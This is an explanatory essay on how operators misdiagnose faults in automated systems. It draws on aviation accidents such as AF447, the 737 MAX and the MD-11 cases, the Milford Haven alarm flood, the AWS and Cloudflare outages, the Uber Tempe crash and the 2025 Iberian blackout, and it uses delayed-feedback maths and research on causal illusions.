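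AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA as listing both the inconsistent airspeeds and the pilots' inappropriate control inputs among the causes. The crew recognized that the airspeed was unreliable but did not carry out the checklist for that problem. The BEA also found that the successive failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes or find the right procedure.

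### One bad sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX accidents show the effects of a shared cause in a cockpit. The aircraft had software called MCAS that moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. A high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it.

On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what followed. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. When the crew retracted the wing flaps, the automated system MCAS moved the stabilizer for ten seconds. The pilots countered it with switches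 on their control wheels, and about five seconds later it moved the stabilizer again. MCAS paused while the flaps were extended, then activated more than 20 times in six minutes.

All these effects came from the same wrong number, but a pilot could easily see them as a stall, an airspeed fault, an altitude fault and a trim fault, each suggesting a different response. The automatic movement also kept stopping and starting, which made it look less like the steady runaway that the emergency procedure was meant for.

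The crew of the previous flight on the same aircraft had faced the same fault and landed safely. They noticed the stabilizer moving automatically and used the cutout switches to disconnect its motor. When the captain switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. This test usefully separated the trim problem from everything else. The crew still went through three checklists.

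On March 10, 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving readings that were wrong by about 59 degrees. The crew discussed the switches that cut power to the stabilizer motor and apparently used them, but the stabilizer was already holding the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. The motor appears from the flight data to have been on again about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then moved the stabilizer nose-down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

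Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unintended movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately relieve the force on the controls and follow memorized procedures. It rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

Boeing checked this rating with pilots in a simulator, but it made the stabilizer move directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore never had to notice the movement while the control column was shaking and they were getting alerts about speed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts, and noted that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could produce, and to require systems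 that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

Three flights are enough to show that a designer cannot count on crews to respond correctly at once, but too few to estimate how often they would. The NTSB noted when it issued the recommendations that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so the report does not settle how much responsibility they had.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

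In a large plant, one fault can set off hundreds of alarms. An alarm flood occurs when more alarms arrive than an operator can read and act on in the time available. All the alarms may be correct, so better sensors won't necessarily help.

On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, an explosion caused major fires. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, states that a control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel and could not get out. As at Three Mile Island, the operators had wrong information about the most important valve.

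The operators could have found the contradiction by comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it. But the control panel graphics did not give them the overview of the process they needed, and the alarms left them little time to work one out themselves. In the eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms between them and spent ten seconds on each, they would have needed 23 minutes to read and assess them all.

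A flood of alarms makes it harder to see that they share a cause. When liquid backs up in one vessel, pressures and levels elsewhere soon pass their limits, and each sets off another alarm. An operator working through the list spends most of the time on consequences of the original fault. Silencing the alarms without reading them saves time but may hide the one that identifies the fault.

The regulator found that too many alarms had made the operators' response less effective. It also criticized the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Operators can shut down a plant without a complete diagnosis, and when alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them, a diagnosis may not come in time. But shutting down has its own costs and risks, and operators who have dealt with many brief floods of alarms may expect the latest one to pass too. The industry later adopted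 standards for how many alarms an operator should have to handle.

### Is the right signal obvious only afterwards?

It is easy to judge these accidents with the hindsight that Dekker objected to in accident reports. The high drain pipe temperature at Three Mile Island looks decisive to a reader who knows that the valve was open, but to the operators it was one reading among many.

The tank example shows how unfair this can be. Of every 103 times that an operator hears the alarm and sees a normal gauge, the tank is fine 99 times and about to overflow four times. An operator who always trusts the gauge is right 96% of the time, but investigators will examine only the four overflows, where the operator will appear to have ignored a clear warning. Interviews may not correct this impression if survivors, like Mosier's pilots, remember cues that were never there.

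The objection is weaker against the experiments. Skitka told the students before they started that the gauges were always right, so the correct signal was not chosen in hindsight. The objection is also weaker against the organizations involved in the accidents, because in each case someone had evidence of the problem in advance and more than a few minutes to think about it. The relief valve at Three Mile Island had stuck open a year earlier. Airbus and Air France knew about problems with the speed probes and, according to AVweb, had begun modifying aircraft two days before flight 447 crashed. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight reported the airspeed and altitude alerts to an engineer after landing.

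It is harder to say whether a particular crew should have found the answer. The fairest test is to give other crews the same signals in a simulator, without telling them what is wrong, and see what they do. Boeing could have done this before the 737 MAX entered service, but its simulator tests did not include the alerts that a faulty sensor would cause.

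## How oscillating automatic corrections mislead diagnosis

Signals can also contradict each other over time even when each is accurate, as when a service fails, recovers and fails again. Sometimes the automation causes these swings by correcting an error too strongly and too late. Operators then have trouble finding the cause, because the symptoms keep disappearing, and judging a repair, because the system might have improved without it.

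### Why late corrections cause swings

Suppose the level reading in the factory tank reaches the automatic controller ten minutes late. When the water is too high, the controller lowers it. When the water returns to its target of three metres, the controller is still acting on a reading from ten minutes earlier, so it keeps lowering the water. The level ends up too low, and the controller then raises it too far for the same reason.

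The simplest equation for this behaviour is:

x′(t) = −k·x(t−τ)

Here x(t) is the error at time t, measured in centimetres of water above the target, and x′(t) is how fast the error is changing. The delay is τ (tau), so x(t−τ) is the error τ minutes ago. The gain, k, is the strength of the correction. If k is 0.1 per minute and the reading is 10 centimetres too high, the controller lowers the water by one centimetre a minute. The minus sign means the correction works against the error.

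What happens next depends on k multiplied by τ. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) gives the limits. Starting from a steady error, the level returns to its target without overshooting if kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, it overshoots and swings, but the swings die away. Above π/2 they grow. With a ten-minute delay, the equation gives these results:

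| Gain (k), per minute | kτ | What the water level does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.3 | Returns to three metres without overshooting |
| 0.1 | 1 | Swings every 47 minutes, each swing about 22% as large as the one before |
| 0.157 | 1.57 | Swings every 40 minutes, always by the same amount |
| 0.2 | 2 | Swings every 38 minutes, each swing almost twice as large as the one before |

Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derived both limits with elementary mathematics. An error that shrinks smoothly has the form e^(−at), where a is its rate of decline. Putting this into the equation gives:

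aτ × e^(−aτ) = kτ

The left side has a maximum of 1/e, at aτ = 1. If kτ is larger than 1/e, no smooth decline satisfies the equation, so the level must oscillate.

At the upper limit, the error follows a steady wave, x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast it swings. The left side of the original equation is then −ω·sin(ωt), and the right side is −k·cos(ωt − ωτ). The two sides are equal if ωτ is π/2 and k equals ω, so kτ must be π/2. A full swing takes 2π/ω, which equals 4τ, or four times the delay. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (Ohira and Ohira, 2022) gives the same result, and *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) applies it to a very different system.

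The delay is therefore a quarter of a swing, which can mislead someone who looks at the tank only once. When the water is furthest from its target, the controller is acting on a reading from ten minutes earlier, when the level was right, so it is making no correction. An operator could easily conclude that the controller is broken or too weak. But raising its gain would make the swings grow. To shrink them, the operator needs to lower the gain or shorten the delay.

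Wang also showed that the error dies away fastest when kτ is 1/e. Tuning a controller to settle as quickly as possible therefore leaves it on the edge of overshooting. If the delay later becomes more than about 4.3 times as long, perhaps because of a slow network, the swings will grow even though nobody has changed the controller's settings.

Real systems are more complicated. For example, a valve can open only so far, so growing swings eventually level off. Still, operators can use the equation for diagnosis. If the tank keeps swinging every 40 minutes, they should look for a delay of about ten minutes somewhere in the loop.

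### Pilots out of step with their aircraft

A person can cause the same swings as an automatic controller. For example, a pilot sees that the nose is too high and pushes the stick forward. The aircraft responds late, so the pilot pushes harder. The nose then drops too far, and the pilot pulls back too hard. Pilots and engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation.

The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) preferred the term "pilot-involved oscillation" to "pilot-induced oscillation", because "induced" suggests that the pilot is to blame. It attributed most of the severe cases to the aircraft's design. Almost every aircraft with fly-by-wire controls, which carry the pilot's commands electronically, had experienced at least one such oscillation or a related problem during development.

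On April 25, 1992, a YF-22 prototype fighter was making a low pass over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California for a photo session. When the pilot raised the landing gear to climb away, the nose began to swing up and down about once every 1.5 seconds. The aircraft was only about 40 feet up, and after four or five swings it hit the runway. The pilot got out safely, but the accident destroyed the aircraft.

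The pilot at first thought that something on the aircraft had failed, but *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (National Research Council, 1997) reports that nothing had. Raising the gear had automatically changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. The change was much larger than the designers intended at low altitude, because the flight test team had left on a system that turned the engine nozzles to help steer, though the test procedures required them to switch it off. The pilot's usual stick movements suddenly had a much larger effect (a higher gain). Investigators tried to reproduce the event with pilots in simulators but couldn't.

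The tail surfaces were also moving at their maximum speed. When a pilot commands faster movement than that, the surfaces fall behind the stick and the delay grows. In the 1993 crash of a Swedish JAS 39 fighter at an air display, the delay between the stick and the aircraft's pitch response grew from under 100 milliseconds to around 800. In the simple equation, a pilot with a gain of 2 per second would go from a kτ of 0.2, with no overshoot, to 1.6, with growing swings. Real aircraft don't follow that equation exactly, but it helps explain why test pilots describe aircraft that were easy to control moments before a severe oscillation.

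Often the best response to an oscillation is to stop trying to correct it. In 1960 an early T-38 trainer began to oscillate while its pilot was applying no force to the stick. The automatic stabilizer was causing the swings, so the pilot switched it off and tried to steady the aircraft by hand. Within a cycle or so, a much more violent oscillation had reached 5 g in each direction, and it grew to 8 g, close to the aircraft's design limit. It ended when the pilot stopped trying to correct it.

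The T-38 pilot correctly identified the first problem, then contributed to a second one that felt much the same. Letting go would also have been far riskier at 40 feet. The committee thought investigators can often work out afterwards what a pilot could have done, but that pilots typically can't find and carry out those actions in time.

### When a person and a machine correct the same error

Suppose the tank's controller has a gain of 0.1 per minute and a ten-minute delay, so kτ is 1 and the swings die away without intervention. An impatient operator watching the same late reading starts correcting by hand with the same gain. The combined gain is 0.2 per minute, which raises kτ to 2, and the swings grow. Either the controller or the operator alone would have brought the tank under control. An operator who has forgotten that the controller is still on may also mistake its corrections for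 a new fault.

Two MD-11 airliner accidents show other ways a crew and an autopilot can work against each other. In July 1996, American Airlines flight 107 was descending to 24,000 feet on autopilot. With about 1,000 feet to go, the captain worried that the aircraft would not level off and told the first officer to slow the descent. The first officer turned a small wheel on the autopilot panel seven times, but this had no useful effect.

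The autopilot had been trying to level off all along. As the NTSB explained in a 1999 letter to the FAA, each turn of the wheel cancelled the manoeuvre, and the autopilot could not resume it until the wheel had been still for two seconds. The crew's corrections therefore kept interrupting the level-off, which made more corrections seem necessary. The airline's operations and training staff didn't know about the two-second delay, and the manufacturer's manuals didn't mention it.

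The captain then pulled on the control column before disconnecting the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up at 2.3 g and went through several more swings, seriously injuring one passenger.

In June 1997, the captain of Japan Airlines flight 706 thought the aircraft was about to exceed its maximum speed in a descent. According to the NTSB, the captain pulled on the control column with the autopilot still on, until a force of about 50 pounds made it disconnect. The autopilot no longer opposed that force, so the aircraft abruptly pitched up. The loads then swung between +2.78 and −0.5 g. Four people were seriously injured, and one of them, a flight attendant, died 20 months later.

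The Japanese investigators also blamed the captain's control inputs for the first pitch-up and the swings that followed. ALPA Japan, a pilots' association, rejected that conclusion on technical grounds in *The misconceptions of the accident investigation by Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission* (2014). Because the captain's role is disputed, the American Airlines case is the safer example.

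When a person and an automated system make opposing corrections, the system can appear stable. In April 1994, a pilot on a China Airlines flight approaching Nagoya accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew later engaged the autopilot, which moved the stabilizer to raise the nose while the pilot pushed the column forward to keep descending. By the time the pilot disconnected the autopilot and tried to climb away, the stabilizer was so far out of position that the nose rose to 52.6 degrees. The aircraft slowed to 78 knots and stalled at 1,800 feet, and the pilot could not recover.

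### Alternating health checks at Amazon Web Services

Cloud services make thousands of automatic corrections a day, mostly without anyone noticing. On October 19 and 20, 2025, several of these corrections went wrong at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events in Pacific time.

The trouble began at 11:48 PM, when a program relied on an out-of-date check. Independent copies of the program updated the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a widely used database. Before applying a new list of addresses, each copy checked once that its list was newer than the last one applied. One copy ran so slowly that its check was no longer valid by the time it applied its list. It replaced a newer list with an old one, which another copy then deleted as obsolete. This left the database with no address, and engineers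 had to fix the problem by hand.

They restored the addresses by 2:25 AM, but the failure had also disrupted the systems that start new servers. When those systems recovered, they had a large backlog of network settings to send out. New servers went into service before all their settings had arrived.

AWS's load balancers, which spread incoming connections across many servers, rely on automatic health checks. If a component fails a check, the automation stops sending traffic to it until it passes one. Because of the missing settings, some checks failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The results alternated between failing and healthy, so the automation kept removing working components and returning them.

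This switching overloaded the health-check system, which delayed the checks further. The delays triggered a failover, a larger automatic correction meant to guard against broken equipment. The failover took whole groups of equipment out of service, and customers' connections failed where the remaining equipment could not carry the load.

Connection errors began to rise at 5:30 AM. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36, engineers disabled the automatic failover, which brought all the healthy equipment back into service and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 PM, after the server systems had recovered.

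The switch that solved the problem came two hours and 44 minutes after the alert. The alternating results may have contributed to the delay, since anyone checking a component could have found it broken and then, a little later, working. But the engineers were also dealing with the backlog, and AWS did not say what they believed at the time, so we can't tell whether the health checks misled them.

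Turning off a safety feature during an outage is also a hard decision, because if the equipment really had been failing, disabling the failover would have sent customers to broken machines. Meanwhile, from 7:04 AM, the failed checks led automation to shut down servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs, while AWS still had trouble starting replacements. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when checks fail.

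### Good and bad files at Cloudflare

On November 18, 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, misread a fluctuating fault. Matthew Prince (2025) published a detailed account the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

Cloudflare's network uses a file of traits to tell human visitors from automated ones. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and the system quickly sent it to every machine. On November 18, engineers were gradually changing permissions on the computers that ran the database. When the query ran on a computer with the new permissions, it listed many traits twice. The software that read the file had a limit of 200 traits. The file normally held about 60, but the bad files exceeded the limit and crashed the software.

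Every five minutes, the network could receive either a good file or a bad one. It failed, recovered for a while and failed again, which Prince called very unusual for an internal error. The engineers suspected an attack. There had recently been a series of very large ones, and Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, went down at about the same time. An attack could have explained both failures, but the status page failure turned out to be a coincidence.

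The fluctuation came from the gradual rollout, not from overcorrection. Engineers often introduce changes gradually to limit the damage if something goes wrong, but here doing so also made the fault harder to recognize. Once the change had reached every computer in the group, all the files were bad and the network stayed down.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. For the next hour and a half, the team focused on a storage service that seemed to be the source, trying measures such as redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic.

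Prince does not say when the team stopped suspecting an attack, so we can't say how much of the two-hour diagnosis was due to the fluctuation. Engineers might also have needed a long time to trace a steady failure to a database permissions change. But Prince wrote directly that the fluctuation made it unclear what was happening and contributed to the wrong diagnosis, so this incident is better evidence than the AWS outage.

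### Why useless fixes seem to work

An engineer might limit a suspicious account just before a good file arrives. If the network then recovers within minutes, the engineer has good reason to think the account was the problem.

If each cycle has an even chance of looking healthy, a useless fix will appear to work for one cycle half the time, but for five cycles in a row only about 3% of the time (½⁵, or 1/32). At five minutes a cycle, the engineer would have to wait 25 minutes to see five cycles, with customers offline if the fix is useless.

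Even then, the chance that the fix is useless may be well above 3%, because most of the things people try in an outage don't work. Suppose that a fix has a 20% chance of being right before anyone tries it, and that the right fix makes every later cycle healthy. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Healthy cycles in a row after the fix | Chance of seeing this if the fix is useless | Chance that the fix is right |
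|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 67% |
| 5 | 3% | 89% |

After one healthy cycle, a fix is still more likely to be useless than right. Trying several fixes makes a false success more likely. If a team tries five useless fixes for one cycle each, there is a 97% chance that at least one will seem to work.

When failures are rare, a team has to wait even longer to tell whether a fix worked. If a system looks healthy in 80% of cycles, a useless fix has a 33% chance of appearing to work for five cycles in a row. The team would have to wait 14 cycles to get that chance below 5%.

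These figures assume that the cycles are independent, like coin tosses. A regular swing can be more deceptive. People tend to step in when things look worst, and in a tank that swings every 40 minutes, the worst moment is always followed by ten minutes of improvement, so a useless fix made then will seem to work every time. The operator has to wait at least one full swing to see whether the level gets just as bad again.

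A fix that helps can also seem to have failed. If it reduces the share of failing cycles from a half to a quarter, the next cycle still has a one-in-four chance of failing, and if it does, the team may undo the fix. But deliberately undoing a fix can be a good test when it is safe. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight ran such a test by briefly switching the stabilizer motor back on.

Psychologists have studied this kind of false credit for decades, mostly with imaginary medicines. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* describes the standard experiment. Participants see patients one at a time and learn whether each took a drug and whether each recovered. They then rate the drug's effectiveness, usually from 0 to 100. Recovery is equally likely with and without the drug, so the correct rating is zero, but participants often rate the drug higher.

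The effect is stronger when recovery is common. According to the review *Illusions of causality*, people consistently give more credit to a useless action if the outcome they want happens 75% of the time than if it happens 25%. If the same is true of operators, they will be easiest to fool when a system fails only occasionally.

Some of the differences between these experiments and real systems don't seem to matter much. Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019), in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions*, still found the effect when the outcome varied by degrees, as a server's response time does, instead of being a simple recovery or failure. *Causal illusions in the classroom* cites another experiment in which it appeared when people saw only one case a day for 24 days.

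People also overrate a treatment more if they use it often. In *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, participants who knew that a medicine had side effects used it less and were less likely to overestimate its effectiveness. This suggests that operators should sometimes leave a cycle alone, or apply a fix to only half the servers, to see what happens without the fix. Training may also help. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports a modest benefit and notes that people are generally good at recognizing real causes.

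### Experiments on faults that come and go

There is very little direct evidence on how operators judge repairs to a fluctuating system. The participants in the medicine experiments didn't have to understand a machine, read logs or deal with waiting customers. Real operators know more about their systems, which may protect them from misjudging repairs, but they are also under more pressure. The closest experiments with machines are old, used students and measured something slightly different.

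In *Effect of Test Result Uncertainty*, Baran (1982) had 64 students look for faults in a simulated electronic system with 25 components. For some students, every test result was correct. For others, a quarter of all results were wrong, half of the "good" results read "bad", or half of the "bad" results read "good". The last condition resembles an intermittent fault, which often disappears during testing.

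Students missed more faulty components in all three conditions where results could be wrong than in the one without errors. But Baran found no significant difference among the three, so the students seem to have had about as much trouble with faults that didn't show up in the results as with false alarms. With only 16 students in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

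Baran also cited studies of military aircraft electronics in which about 30% of maintenance actions involved removing a part that later passed testing. Technicians may have picked the wrong part, or the part may have had an intermittent fault that did not appear on the test bench. A technician who gets such a part back cannot easily tell which happened.

An operator's actions can also make symptoms disappear. For example, closing the valves on both sides of a leaking pipe stops the leak and hides it. Kim, Yoon and Choi (1997) studied this in *A Symptom-Bookkeeping Aiding for Fault Diagnosis in Dynamic Systems*, using twelve students and a simulation of a nuclear plant's backup water supply. Half of the experiment's screens included a running log of what the student had done and seen, and let the student mark important moments.

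On five unfamiliar faults, students with the log took an average of 424 seconds to find the cause, compared with 815 seconds for those without it. They also needed only about a third as many checks. The log helped after students had noticed that something was wrong, when those without it repeated tests or forgot an earlier symptom and started investigating a new one. It did not help them notice the problem any sooner.

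Twelve students are too few to show how much a log would help in a real control room, and these students could have worked out why their symptoms disappeared. The Cloudflare engineers had no such clue when their network recovered. Barlas and Dalkıran's diving game, in which many players blamed imaginary currents for swings they had caused themselves, is closer to the engineers' situation.

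## When events move faster than people can respond

Cloudflare's engineers needed about two hours to work out what was wrong, and they could still repair their network then. Other systems do permanent damage within minutes or seconds, so an alert, well-trained operator who is right about the cause may still act too late.

### The time budget

An operator can prevent harm only if every step of the response fits into the time before the harm becomes irreversible:

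sensing + detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time until irreversible harm

Sensing ends when a change appears on the display, and detection ends when the operator notices it. Diagnosis means working out what is wrong, and decision means choosing what to do about it. Action includes the time the system takes to respond, such as the time a car takes to stop after the driver touches the brake. The time budget compares the total time these stages take with the time available.

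Suppose a valve jams open on a factory tank, and the tank will overflow in ten minutes. The display updates once a minute, and the operator looks at it every five minutes.

| Step | Average time (minutes) | Longest time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Detection | 2.5 | 5 |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 2 |
| Decision | 1 | 1 |
| Action: walking to a hand valve and closing it | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 12 |

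On average, the operator finishes with a minute to spare, but the tank overflows 30% of the time because the valve sometimes jams just after the operator has looked. An alarm would solve this by removing most of the detection time. If the tank took only five minutes to overflow, however, an alarm would not be enough, because the last three steps take six minutes.

### How quickly drivers take over

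Researchers have measured this kind of response most often in automated cars that ask the driver to take control. Takeover time usually runs from the car's request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, pooled 129 studies. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reused 519 of its takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports an average of 2.72 seconds.

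A short average takeover time doesn't mean that every driver can respond in time. Suppose a designer allows five seconds for a takeover, and 95 of every 100 drivers take two seconds while the other five take 16. The average is only 2.7 seconds, but five drivers respond far too late. The average would be the same if all 100 drivers took 2.7 seconds and responded in time.

An average of group averages hides slow drivers even more. Each of the 519 values was already the mean of one group in one experiment, so the data behind the 2.72-second average didn't show individual drivers, such as one who took 16 seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should publish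 the whole distribution.

Their drivers faced no emergency, and some might have taken over faster with an obstacle ahead, because takeover time depends on urgency and on how much time the driver has. A fast takeover can still be a bad one, since the measured time ends when the driver first touches the controls, which may be before they understand the traffic.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

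On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, with an operator in the driver's seat. The table draws on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and press accounts of the investigation.

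| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian while travelling at about 45 mph | |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Changed its classification of her several times | Looked down toward a phone for an extended period |
| 1.2 | Identified an imminent collision and began a one-second pause | |
| About 1 | Still in the pause | Looked back at the road |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer left |
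| 0 | Struck the pedestrian at 39 mph | |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early, but for more than four seconds the software failed to predict her path correctly. Smart Cities Dive attributes this to the software's changing classifications of her. The designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the system finally classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path.

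The pause then took up most of the remaining time. Uber's engineers had added it to keep the car from braking or swerving violently in response to false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. During the pause, the system was supposed to alert the operator and hand over control. Even if the alert sounded at the start of the pause, the operator had only 1.2 seconds, less than half the average takeover time in the experiments.

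By then nobody could have stopped the car in time. At 45 mph on a dry road, a car that brakes hard (slowing by 7 metres per second every second) needs about 29 metres to stop. A car travelling at a steady 45 mph covers that distance in about 1.4 seconds, so the brakes had to be fully on by that long before impact. Full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a collision, and relied on the operator to brake instead.

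An operator had about 4.2 seconds to notice the pedestrian, understand the danger and press the pedal, measured from when the car first detected her to the last moment for braking. This figure is rough because a person might have seen her earlier or later than the sensors did. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of complacency. It also criticized Uber for doing too little to prevent such distraction and for turning off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The car's warning came too late to help an operator who was not already watching the road.

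### The half hour before the Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal cut off power to more than 50 million people. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. During the half hour before it, grid controllers had successfully dealt with one problem in ways that made another more likely.

The other problem was high voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. When some equipment supplies more reactive power than other equipment absorbs, the voltage rises. Lightly loaded power lines supply reactive power. Shunt reactors, large coils that controllers switch on or off, lower the voltage by absorbing it.

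Power plants can absorb reactive power too. Spain's rules required conventional plants to absorb more or less of it depending on the voltage. Its solar and wind plants instead absorbed an amount proportional to their output, so when they generated less electricity, they absorbed less reactive power regardless of the voltage.

At 12:03 PM, voltage and power flows began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds. The swings lasted nearly five minutes, and the voltage at one substation on the 400-kilovolt (kV) network swung by as much as 33 kV from peak to trough, according to the Spanish government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025). *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the grid operator Red Eléctrica, traces the swings to a probable fault in the controls of a solar plant in Badajoz. At 12:19 PM a slower swing began,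 in which the Spanish and Portuguese grids oscillated against the rest of the European grid about once every five seconds.

Red Eléctrica's controllers followed procedures they had agreed with their French counterparts. They reduced exports to France and later to Portugal, connected more power lines, and set a direct-current link to send France a constant 1,000 megawatts (MW). Both swings died away. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) shows that damping, a measure of how quickly swings fade, rose from near zero to about 6% during the first swing and 4% during the second.

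But connecting a line adds a source of reactive power, and reducing exports leaves the existing lines more lightly loaded. Both raise the voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), an academic review by the UK Energy Research Centre, also concluded that the standard response to the swings had worsened the high-voltage problem.

The controllers were worried about low voltage because the bottom of each swing briefly took parts of the network below 375 kV. They switched off eight reactors between 12:04 and 12:24. From 12:22 the voltage rose across the country, and between 12:26 and 12:28 they switched five reactors on. They had just switched off three of those five, including one at Morata that had been off for only four minutes. The other five of the original eight stayed off.

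At 12:26 the controllers also arranged for a gas plant in the south to start up and help control the voltage. The plant was still hot from running until 9:00 that morning, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

### The last 90 seconds

The Spanish government describes the voltage at 12:30 as high but falling, while Red Eléctrica describes it as still rising. It was certainly rising from 12:32:00, and at one substation it went from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds.

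The times and losses below come mainly from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's grid operators, and its panel of 49 experts included national regulators.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large solar and wind plants reduce their output, and therefore absorb less reactive power | About 500 MW |
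| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Solar and wind plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Further plants disconnect |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are disconnected | Further plants disconnect |
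| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses | All that remained |

The three disconnections starting at 12:32:57 removed 2,010 MW, or 8% of demand in mainland Spain, in about 21 seconds. Each one also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the remaining plants and led more of them to disconnect in a cascade.

The grid's automatic defences responded to the frequency, which was falling as plants disconnected, rather than to the rising voltage. They cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage further. The link to France also kept exporting 1,000 MW until the last moment, because the controllers had put it in constant-power mode to damp the swings.

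About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. ENTSO-E's panel concluded that controllers could not have connected the rest by hand in the final 38 seconds, a finding Albustami and Taha cite in *The Iberian Blackout*. A few minutes earlier, the controllers had taken one to three minutes to connect five reactors. At that pace they could have connected one to three more in 38 seconds, but only if they spent none of that time noticing the voltage rise or deciding what to do.

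### Red Eléctrica's defence

Red Eléctrica argued that damping the swings had to come first and that its measures worked each time. It blamed conventional plants for absorbing less reactive power than the rules required, and other plants for disconnecting while the voltage was still within limits. In its press statement *The SO presents its report* (2025), it added that its reactors had worked correctly but could not make up for plants that failed to adjust continuously.

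Much of this is well supported. Ignoring the swings would have been dangerous. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe how swings on the lines between California and Oregon grew from about 25 MW to 1,600 MW in 70 seconds in August 1996 and ended in a blackout. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, ENTSO-E's panel also found that several large conventional plants had met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time, and that some plants had disconnected too early.

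Red Eléctrica's claim of extraordinary bad luck is weaker. Engineers design grids to survive the loss of any one major component, and the company counted 12 such failures that day. But by its own account, each disconnection raised the voltage and caused others, so the failures were not independent and counting them separately overstates the bad luck.

The company also wrote that nothing before noon could have predicted what followed. Several electricity companies told the government's committee that the morning's voltage changes were unusual, and ENTSO-E dates the first significant ones to 10:30. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that Red Eléctrica still denied any wrongdoing after the panel's report. The panel did not assign liability.

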